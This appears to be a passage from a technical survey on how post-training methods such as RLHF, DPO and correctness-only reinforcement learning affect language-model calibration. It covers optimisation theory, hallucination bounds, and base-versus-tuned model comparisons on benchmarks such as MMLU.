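One assumption is that base models already make every easily learnable adjustment that would lower their loss. Nakkiran and colleagues support this with a 2024 theorem by Błasiok and colleagues. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, those adjustments cannot improve a slightly larger network that has the lowest loss achievable at its size. The theorem covers only the best network of a given size, which gradient descent on a large language model may not find.

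The other step concerns which adjustments are easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting the probability of a meaning at the first token. Suppose that in the *Middlemarch* example the model needs to multiply the probability of all answers that mean George Eliot by 0.64. It can do this by multiplying the probability of each possible next token by $1 - 0.36g$ and rescaling, where $g$ is the chance that an answer continuing with that token will mean George Eliot. For "George", $g$ is close to 1, so the factor is about 0.64. For "Jane", $g$ is close to 0, so the factor is about 1. An answer that opens with "It" could become "It was George Eliot" or "It was Jane Austen". If half of these answers name Eliot, the factor is 0.82, but the model can apply it only if it can estimate that fraction in advance.

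Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities from the original ones and these values of $g$. A model with access to the values could therefore represent the adjustment, but the proof does not establish whether the model would learn it in training.

Their overall claim, which they label heuristic, is that a base model will be calibrated over meanings if it could easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it cannot identify the right answer. In their experiments, base models that learned this prediction task better also tended to be better calibrated. The condition is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a hard mathematics problem that the model solves by writing out its reasoning, because the answer depends on steps it has not yet written. The theory therefore does not predict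 calibration after chain-of-thought reasoning, even in a base model.

The theory is also limited to the probability of the top class, because calibrating every class would require a family of adjustments too large to learn. Strictly, it applies only to questions from the distribution the model trained on, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining data is so broad that models behave as if they had trained on common test sets.

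The theory depends on the loss function, so it covers both pretraining and instruction tuning, which use log loss. It does not predict whether RLHF, DPO or RLVR will improve or harm calibration. Explaining why these methods might harm calibration requires looking at what they optimise.

### The distribution that RLHF aims for

For each prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the distribution over responses $\pi$ that maximises

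$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $r$ is the score from the reward model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually after instruction tuning. The number $\beta$ sets how much reward it takes to justify moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best possible solution. Writing out the divergence turns the objective into

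$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution because it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum $Z(x)$ gives one:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum therefore multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

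Suppose that, on a set of questions with two possible answers, the starting model gives the first answer a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. The first answer is right on 70% of the questions, so the model is calibrated. If the reward model always scores the first answer one point higher than the second, and $\beta$ is 0.5, reward training multiplies the odds of the first answer by $e^{1/0.5} = 7.39$. The odds rise from 2.33 to 17.2, and the probability rises from 0.7 to 0.945. The first answer is still right on only 70% of the questions, so the model's confidence is now 24.5 percentage points too high.

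| $\beta$ | Confidence after training | Accuracy of the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.70 |

Log loss would penalise this change, which raises it from 0.61 to 0.91 at $\beta = 0.5$. A user who receives one randomly sampled answer would still benefit. The starting model's samples are right 58% of the time, because it sometimes picks the less likely answer, while the tuned model's are right 68% of the time. Reward training can therefore improve the answers people see while making the model's probabilities less reliable.

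Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence from the reward. On this reading, the tuned model stays calibrated if the reward contains as much new information about the right answer as the formula assumes. In the example, the reward contains no such information, because the reward model gives the first answer a higher score whether or not it is right.

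The strength of the evidence also depends on $\beta$, which the developer chooses. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in reward. If the difference is one point, people prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time, or with odds of 2.7 to 1. Setting $\beta$ to 0.5 squares these odds to 7.4 to 1, as if a second, independent comparison had given the same result. The formula would therefore count the evidence twice, even if people's preferences were good evidence of truth.

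Real training may not reach this optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. The formula therefore shows which way training pushes the probabilities, but how far they move depends on the training run.

The effect also depends on which confidence score is measured. Suppose a model answers the question about France with "Paris" at 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4, and London at 0.1. The London answers are split between a bare word and a full sentence in the same 5:4 ratio. A reward of one point for full sentences, again with $\beta = 0.5$, lowers the string "Paris" to 0.13 and raises "It's Paris" to 0.77, but the two still total 0.9. A reward for style can therefore change string probabilities without affecting semantic confidence, provided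 that right and wrong answers are equally likely to have the rewarded style.

### DPO has the same optimum

DPO uses no reinforcement learning, but Rafailov and colleagues designed it to reach the same distribution. They rearrange the formula for $\pi^*$ to express the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\bigr].$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the $Z(x)$ terms, which would be expensive to compute, cancel out. Training then minimises

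$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ the logistic function. If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences and the network is flexible enough, the distribution with the lowest expected loss is the RLHF optimum for the corresponding reward.

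DPO also uses a log loss, but it scores the probability that a person prefers one response to another, whereas pretraining scores the probability of the next token. In the example, moving the first answer from 0.7 to 0.945 gives an implied reward difference of 1 and a predicted preference of 73%. The tuned model is then perfectly calibrated about which answer people prefer, even though it is badly overconfident about which one is right. Replacing reinforcement learning with DPO therefore does not by itself remove the pressure towards overconfidence.

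### When one temperature can undo the change

If RLHF changed all probabilities in the same simple way, temperature scaling could reverse it. This happens when the reward is linear in the log-probability under the starting model. With $r(x,y) = a\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + b(x)$, where $b(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1 + a/\beta}.$$

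Such a reward is higher for responses to which the model already gave high probability. With $a = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the exponent is 2.5, and an answer's probability rises from 0.7 to 0.89. When the answer is a single token, such as an option letter, dividing the tuned model's logits by 2.5 restores the original probabilities exactly on every question. For longer answers, dividing the logits at each step differs from raising the whole answer's probability to a power, because the software rescales the distribution after every token.

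The effect of a reward that always adds one point to the first answer cannot be corrected this way. The table compares this reward with the linear reward on three two-answer questions and gives the temperature that would restore the original confidence on each.

| Starting confidence | Linear reward | Temperature needed | Fixed one-point reward | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 5.9 |
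| 0.7 | 0.89 | 2.5 | 0.945 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 2.5 | 0.985 | 1.9 |

A temperature of 3.4 would correct the middle question but lower the last one to 0.78, making the model underconfident there. Subtracting 2 from the log-odds of the first answer would correct all three questions, but temperature scaling can only divide the log-odds. The questions keep their original order in both columns, so a reviewer who reads the least confident answers first would notice no difference.

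The ranking of answers by reliability is lost when the size of the reward varies from question to question. If the reward adds one point to an answer with confidence 0.7 on one question and nothing to an answer with confidence 0.9 on another, their confidences become 0.945 and 0.90. The less reliable answer now ranks higher, and a correction that only rescales confidence cannot fix this. Worse, the reward may favour the less probable answer to a question. One point raises an answer at 0.3 to 0.76, so the model's top answer is right 30% of the time. Temperature scaling cannot restore the old top answer because it never changes which answer ranks first.

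Under this formula, RLHF can therefore damage calibration alone or discrimination as well. The outcome depends on how the reward relates to the probabilities the model already had, and that relationship has to be measured.

### Rewarding correctness alone

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the optimal model puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because any probability on a response that is not the best lowers the objective. Among the drawbacks they mention is the loss of a full distribution over outputs, which allows the model's uncertainty to be measured.

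RLVR is a natural case to examine, since its reward is often just 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, write the standard objective as the average reward, with no KL penalty. Suppose a model can't determine the answer to a question, and its first candidate has a 70% chance of being right while its second has a 30% chance. If it gives the first answer with probability $a$, its expected reward is

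$$0.7a + 0.3(1-a) = 0.3 + 0.4a.$$

This is a straight line, so the reward is highest at $a = 1$, and would be even if the first answer had only a 51% chance of being right. Log loss on the same question is lowest at $a = 0.7$. If the model puts all its probability on one answer to every question, its right and wrong answers all have a confidence of 1.00, so AUROC falls to 0.5.

Collapse does no harm on questions the model can reliably solve, because a confidence of 1.00 is appropriate there. Real training may not reach full collapse, but Puri and colleagues say that post-training often concentrates a model's answers on a single dominant one, and that many studies have documented this loss of variety after training with right-or-wrong rewards. They contrast such rewards with one where the model also states its confidence and the squared error of that confidence is subtracted. The model then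 does best by stating 0.7 for an answer that has a 70% chance of being right. This reward encourages the model to state calibrated confidence, but it still doesn't encourage calibration in the probability the model assigns to the answer itself.

Scoring only correctness also discourages a model from abstaining when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, abstaining is never optimal, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With $t = 0.9$ the deduction is nine points, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds 90%. They focus on benchmarks because developers tend to optimise models for the tests used to rank them.

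### Why calibrated models hallucinate

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that even if log loss produces calibrated models, better pretraining cannot eliminate hallucinations about some kinds of facts. They consider arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

Their definition of calibration compares the model's probabilities with frequencies in text, whereas the one used to evaluate answers compares confidence with how often the answers are correct. Let $g(y)$ be the probability that the model generates the claim $y$, and $p(y)$ the claim's frequency in the text from which the training data comes. The model is calibrated if the claims it generates with probability $z$ have an average frequency of $z$ in that text.

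The main bound rests on four assumptions:

- Each document contains at most one claim of the relevant kind.
- The training documents are independent samples and contain no false claims.
- False claims outnumber true ones by a factor of at least $e^s$.
- After training, all claims that did not appear in the data are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency.

Then, for any training algorithm and $n$ training documents, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

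$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\varepsilon} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\varepsilon)}{n}}.$$

$\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by $n$, and Mis is the model's miscalibration. Suppose $\widehat{MF}$ is 0.20 and the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that there are a billion documents and that false claims outnumber true ones a million to one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.0002, so just under 20% of the model's claims must be false.

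Facts that appear once matter because their share of all the facts in the corpus is a good estimate of how often a fact in new text will be one the corpus doesn't contain. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 20% of the facts in the corpus appear once, about 20% of the facts in new text will be absent from the corpus. A calibrated model has to give unseen claims a similar share of its probability. Nearly all of those claims are false, and the model has no way to separate the true ones from the rest, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

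The fourth assumption, equal expected frequency, is the most restrictive. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version of the theorem without it, but the error term in that version grows with the number of documents. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this weaker bound becomes vacuous for a large enough corpus. The theorem also does not cover facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known papers, or arithmetic, which follows rules. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for pretrained models to get either of these wrong, so hallucinated references must have another cause, such as limited capacity.

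Kalai and colleagues generalise the result by comparing generation with classification. They divide all plausible strings into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$, and assume that the training distribution contains no errors. A language model can serve as a classifier that labels a string valid if its probability is above $1/|E|$. The test for this classifier is an equal mix of valid text and randomly chosen errors. If it misclassifies a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the test, then the model's rate of generating errors satisfies

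$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability that the model and the training distribution give to the strings above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the size of the slope of the log loss when all those strings are scaled up or down together. If $\delta$ is not zero, rescaling them would reduce the loss, so a well-trained base model should have a small $\delta$. Nakkiran and colleagues apply the same reasoning to meanings, but with a family of adjustments instead of one. Because $\delta$ reflects only a single adjustment, it is a weak measure of calibration. A model that gives every string the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero, and a small $\delta$ doesn't imply a small ECE.

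For arbitrary facts they prove a more specific bound that includes prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". They assume that each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers, and that the training data gives either that answer or an abstention. If sr is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, then with probability at least 99%,

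$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. For birthdays this number is 364. With sr at 0.20, a $\delta$ of zero and a billion examples, the error rate is at least 19%. With a million examples the guarantee falls to 8%, because the third term grows to 0.12. They also prove that a calibrated model can get close to the bound, with an error rate of about sr or slightly less, so calibration doesn't force it to make many more errors than this.

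Neither theorem implies that every system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up answers in a fixed database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, so by their inequality it must have a large $\delta$ wherever the classification problem is hard. Post-training could also reduce hallucinations by moving a model away from the frequencies of its training text. This would make the model less calibrated in the theorems' sense, but its confidence in the answers it gives need not become less accurate.

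### Detecting errors that calibration does not prevent

Suppose a base model has never seen a certain person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Any date it produces is almost certainly wrong, but the model gives that date a probability of only about 0.003, which is also its chance of being right. For Einstein's birthday, which appears in many documents, the model may give the right date a probability of 0.99. A detector with a threshold anywhere between these values would flag the invented date and accept the real one. Kalai and Vempala also consider their theorem consistent with the idea that token probabilities can reveal a model's hallucinations.

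A correctness reward does nothing to preserve this signal. If all 365 dates are equally likely to be right, choosing the same one every time earns the same expected reward as spreading the probability evenly. Training could therefore raise the probability of an invented date from 0.003 to 1.00 without any gain in accuracy, and a detector based on output probability would then accept the date.

Even the base model's signal depends on how closely the training text matches the truth. Suppose 80% of the texts that discuss some question repeat a misconception. Log loss is lowest when the model gives the misconception a probability of 0.8. On a test of such questions, the model would be 80% confident and always wrong, although its probabilities match the text. The theory of semantic calibration does not cover this case, because it applies only when the test's reference answers follow the distribution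 of the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions, as a test that violates this condition.

Preference training could improve the match between confidence and truth when annotators know the right answer. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should learn about it but should not assert it in half of its answers. If the starting model assigns a probability of 0.5 to both the truth and the misconception, a one-point reward for the truth at $\beta = 0.5$ raises the truth's probability to 0.88. The higher confidence is justified because the annotators supply information that the text frequencies lack. If they cannot check the answer, as with an obscure birthday, they may prefer whichever one sounds more certain, and any confidence the model gains from their choices is unfounded.

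## Calibration of released models before and after post-training

Companies that publish model weights often release both a base model and a tuned version. Researchers can give both the same questions and compare how closely each model's probabilities match its accuracy. In most comparisons, the tuned model answers more questions correctly but is more overconfident. The increase in calibration error ranges from about two to more than thirty percentage points, though tuning improves calibration under some conditions.

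### The first comparisons, 2022 and 2023

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested base models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. They labeled the possible answers with letters and took the model's probability for each letter as its confidence in that answer. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on MMLU, on multiple-choice tasks from the large BIG-Bench collection, and on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that are hard for language models. This held even on TruthfulQA, where the theory of semantic calibration does not predict it. Calibration almost always improved with model size, and it improved further when the prompt included solved examples.

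These results depend on the question format. The model has to see the options, because otherwise it would divide its probability between different phrasings of the same answer. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell sharply. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and giving it five solved examples did not fix this. It did better when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, although it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Good calibration on ordinary multiple-choice questions therefore doesn't show that a model can recognise when every option is wrong.

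In a quick extra experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested versions of these models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The tuned models looked very miscalibrated. Dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions. On a two-option question, this lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.86 and one of 0.95 to 0.76.

One temperature worked for all three sets, which suggests that RLHF had sharpened the probabilities fairly evenly, as a reward linear in the base model's log-probability would. However, because a calibration curve averages over many questions, RLHF could have raised confidence too much on some and too little on others while leaving the corrected curve close to the diagonal. That would make the ranking of answers by confidence less reliable. Kadavath and colleagues also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning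 might distort the probabilities in ways that a temperature cannot correct.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares calibration before and after post-training on a subset of MMLU, and later papers often cite the result. The pretrained model had an ECE of 0.007. After training with PPO, the most common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF at the time, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high. Because OpenAI included the probabilities of all four options, overconfidence in the answer the model would give could be about twice the ECE, or 0.15.

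The post-training that worsened GPT-4's calibration also improved its results on factuality tests, according to OpenAI. A model can therefore become less calibrated without making more false statements. But its probabilities become less useful for detecting the false statements that remain, at least for a user who reads them as the chance of being correct.

Tian and colleagues tested free-text answers instead of option letters, comparing Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, before and after RLHF on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. RLHF generally worsened both ECE and the area under the accuracy–coverage curve. For the chat version, they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence in that answer. This gave an ECE of 0.151 on TriviaQA, 0.266 on SciQ and 0.405 on TruthfulQA. These values are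 not directly comparable with OpenAI's because they describe their ECE as an average of squared gaps.

Fitting a temperature to the chat model's confidence reduced the three values only to 0.124, 0.189 and 0.361. This looks less promising than Anthropic's result, but the sampling may explain part of the difference. When all ten sampled answers agree, the estimated probability is 1 for that answer and 0 for every alternative, and no temperature changes either number. The model's own token probabilities would still distinguish an answer at 0.95 from one at 0.999, and a temperature could adjust both values.

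### Six recent pairs and the chat template

People normally use a tuned model through a chat template, a fixed text format that labels the user's and the assistant's parts of a conversation. A base model receives plain text. Comparing the two in their usual settings therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the two effects by testing each tuned model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with the chat template. Both prompts ended in "Answer:", so the next token should be an option letter. The table shows ECE on MMLU for six pairs of open-weight models from 2024 and 2025.

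| Model | Base, plain prompt | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template | Accuracy, base and tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 63%, 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74%, 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 68%, 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81%, 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49%, 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73%, 74% |

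On average, the tuned weights added 13.1 percentage points to ECE and the template added another 2.7. Without the Gemma 3 4B pair, the average for the tuned weights would be 9.3 points. The template added about as much as the tuned weights did for the two Llama models, but almost nothing for Qwen3 4B. The researchers changed the wording of the instruction slightly when they added the template, so some of the template's apparent effect may come from the wording.

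Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options, but their values fit a calculation that uses only the top answer. With the chat template, Gemma 3 4B answered 58% of questions correctly and had a reported ECE of 0.421. If it had put all its probability on one option every time, its ECE would be 0.42 for the top answer and 0.21 across all four options. OpenAI's value of 0.074 does cover all four options, so comparing it directly with 0.421 would exaggerate the difference between the two models.

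If these are values for the top answer, they also show how close each model came to complete certainty. A model that is overconfident at every confidence level cannot have an ECE above its error rate, and it reaches that limit by giving every answer a probability of 1. With the chat template, both Gemma models were at or very near the limit. The Qwen3 models were at 80% to 90% of it, and the Llama models were at just over half. The larger model in each family had a lower ECE, but much of that advantage came from making fewer mistakes. Gemma 3 27B was almost as certain of its wrong answers as Gemma 3 4B.

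Flagging answers whose probability falls below any ordinary threshold would miss nearly all of such a model's errors, although its probabilities might still rank the answers usefully.

Fifteen of the 18 accuracies that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test set had only 285 questions, or five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 0.04 by chance. Most of the base models are therefore hard to distinguish from perfectly calibrated ones, and the rise from 0.057 to 0.080 for Llama 3.1 70B could be noise. The increases for Qwen3 4B and the Gemma models are far too large to be noise.

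The researchers repeated the test with P(True), asking each model about all four options. With the plain prompt, average ECE rose from 0.10 for the base models to 0.27 for the tuned ones. ECE rose in all six pairs, and the same was true with verbalised confidence. The chat template lowered the P(True) ECE of only three of the six tuned models. The effect of tuning is thus much more consistent across confidence scores than the effect of the template.

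*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) also compares base and tuned models on MMLU. ECE rose from 0.036 to 0.210 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.061 to 0.136 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.135 to 0.169 in a third pair. The increase for Llama 3.1 8B was 17 points, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an increase of 10 points when they used the chat template. Both tests used the same model and benchmark, so the choice of questions and prompts must affect the result considerably.

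In the Qwen3-8B pair, post-training seems mainly to have stretched the scale of the probabilities. Fitting a temperature on graded questions lowered the tuned model's ECE to 0.027 and its Brier score from 0.145 to 0.118, close to the base model's 0.117. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 83.2% and 82.8%. Because the Brier scores were nearly equal once the temperature had removed most of the calibration error, post-training cannot have made the model's ranking of answers much worse.

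### Free-text answers from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Nakkiran and colleagues measured semantic confidence on open-ended questions, which are closer to what people ask chatbots. They ran more than 650 tests on base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Nakkiran and colleagues used four sets of questions. TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions, and those in SimpleQA were chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, and most problems in OpenMathInstruct-2 are at competition level. For each of up to 10,000 questions per set, they put five solved examples in the prompt, drew 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped the answers by meaning. They counted the model as right if the largest group matched the reference answer. They measured calibration error with a smoothed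 version of ECE that has no sharp bin edges and behaves much like an ordinary ECE with bins 0.05 wide.

The examples in the prompt showed the model whether to reply in a few words, in a full sentence or, for the maths problems, with its reasoning first. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every test, whether they replied in a few words or a sentence. The sentence format is the harder check because the researchers varied the phrasing of the examples so that the model would word the same answer differently.

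Model size made little difference to calibration. Base models with fewer than a billion parameters were also well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of option letters. The results may differ because small models are bad at linking a letter to the answer it stands for, which doesn't matter when they write the answer out.

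Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. The table gives the smoothed ECE of four pairs on OpenMathInstruct-2. "Short" means the model answered in a few words, and "reasoning" means it wrote out its working first.

| Model | Base, short | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Tuned, short | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
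| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.086 | 0.527 | 0.209 | 0.090 |

When the Qwen3 models answered in a sentence, the calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.03 for the base versions and about 0.50 for the tuned ones. Competition problems are very hard to solve without working, so both versions often guess. When the base models guess, their samples disagree, but the tuned models give the same number much more often than that number is right. A detector that relies on agreement between samples would therefore accept many of the tuned models' wrong answers.

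The three values near 0.95 for short answers from the tuned Qwen3 models are suspicious. To reach them, a model would have to be almost completely certain of answers that are almost all wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues noticed that some models, especially Qwen models, wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a single word, and discarded responses that were too long. The remaining responses may include fragments that are not final answers. The three values probably reflect this formatting problem at least as much as overconfidence, so the results for full sentences are a better guide.

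### When the model reasons first

Many assistants now work through a problem before answering, a practice known as chain of thought. Base models are no longer well calibrated when they do this. Nakkiran and colleagues found them underconfident on both sets of maths problems.

Nakkiran and colleagues describe underconfidence on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest lead. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 attempts at a problem reach the right number and the other 20 give various wrong ones. Its semantic confidence is 0.6, the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. If this happens on nearly every problem, accuracy is close to 100% and the model is underconfident by about 0.4.

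This underconfidence applies to the answer that wins the vote. A user who sees only one of the 50 attempts has a 60% chance of receiving the right number, which equals the semantic confidence. The same score can therefore be too low for a system that takes a vote and about right for one that returns a single attempt.

Post-training reduced calibration error for the three Qwen3 models in the table when they reasoned first. For Qwen3-4B, the error fell from 0.230 to 0.099, while for Mixtral it hardly changed. The tuned models were generally overconfident on this set of problems, so post-training appears to have raised their confidence from below their accuracy to above it, but with a smaller gap than before. On GSM8K, the tuned models remained underconfident. Post-training would produce this pattern if it concentrates a model's answers regardless of how well calibrated the model was beforehand.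 Concentration makes a calibrated model overconfident, but it can bring an underconfident model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

Base models that reason before answering are poorly calibrated, which fits the theory of semantic calibration, since a model can rarely predict its answer to a hard problem before working through it. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this link between prediction and calibration on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question and kept only the final number from each answer. Then they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model, to produce those numbers directly from the question.

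The researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's actual answers and the adapter's predictions on 2,000 held-out questions. Across the 15 combinations of model size and answer style, calibration error was larger where the divergence was larger. The adapter predicted poorly only for answers with reasoning and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This pattern supports the theory, but 15 points from one model family on one set of problems cannot show that being able to predict its own answers makes a model calibrated.

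### Which stage changed the model

A released base model and its tuned version differ by everything the developer did after pretraining, and the tuned version's name can mislead readers about what that was. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that "instruction tuning" harms calibration, but they use the term for all of post-training, not only supervised training on example responses. Developers also publish only some details of how they train their models. OpenAI's GPT-4 report gives few details of the training data or methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise in calibration error from 0.007 to 0.074 came from PPO and how much from any supervised training before it.

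Developers who describe their post-training methods often use something other than RLHF in the strict sense. Meta tuned Llama 3.1 through repeated rounds of supervised training and DPO. Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models largely to imitate larger ones, so some of their overconfidence may come from the larger models. Results for these pairs are therefore evidence about companies' current post-training methods, and only indirect evidence about RLHF.

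Further training does not always make calibration worse. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compares two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and one version of Qwen-VL, which answer questions about images, before and after fine-tuning. It tests them on seven sets of questions that include maths problems and film screenshots. Calibration became worse on some sets but improved on more. The fine-tuning was supervised and used log loss, which doesn't reward overconfidence. The comparison is also less clean than one that starts from a base model, because even before fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5 contained Vicuna, a language model already trained on chat conversations.

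Nakkiran and colleagues looked more closely at individual training stages by comparing three released models: the base model Mistral-7B, a Zephyr version with only supervised instruction tuning, and another Zephyr version with the same kind of tuning followed by DPO. The base and supervised versions were better calibrated, while the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, as expected from the difference in their training losses.

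The two Zephyr versions differ by the DPO stage, so comparing them identifies the source of the calibration loss more precisely than comparing a base model with a finished assistant. RLHF with a separate reward model might have a larger or smaller effect than DPO. The comparison also covers only one 7-billion-parameter lineage, so it cannot show how much the result depends on the preference data or on how far training moved the model from its starting point.

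## Training experiments that separate the stages of post-training

Researchers who train a model themselves can measure its calibration before and after each stage, which developers' releases rarely allow. Their results appear to contradict each other. In a 2023 experiment, supervised instruction tuning raised the calibration error, and RLHF did not measurably raise it further. In a 2026 experiment, supervised training removed most of a model's calibration error, while reinforcement learning and DPO left most of it in place. The GPT-4 result covers all of post-training at once, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it for the common view that instruction tuning and RLHF both hurt calibration. The training experiments suggest that calibration depends less on the type of stage than on what counts as the right answer in its data and how closely the test questions resemble that data.

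### Instruction tuning and RLHF on LLaMA-7B

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model Meta released in 2023, for three epochs (passes through the data) on one of two sets of instructions and responses. An OpenAI model generated the Alpaca set from 175 human-written tasks, while volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant set. When comparing the two sets, the researchers cut them to the same size.

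The model's confidence was defined as the probability of its most likely next token. Expected calibration error (ECE) was calculated with ten bins on each of three tests, in which the model had to continue ordinary text, supply the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answer MMLU questions after seeing five solved examples.

Instruction tuning raised ECE in most runs, and further epochs usually raised it more. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so the increase came mainly from changes in the model's probabilities, not from new mistakes. These values appear only in bar charts. Full tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than LLaMA-7B after one epoch, but its ECE then rose quickly.

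Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the responses in each set are. Alpaca's responses cluster into groups with similar meanings, while OpenAssistant's are more spread out. They admit this explanation rests mostly on intuition. The two sets also differ in who wrote them, and none of the runs changed only a set's variety.

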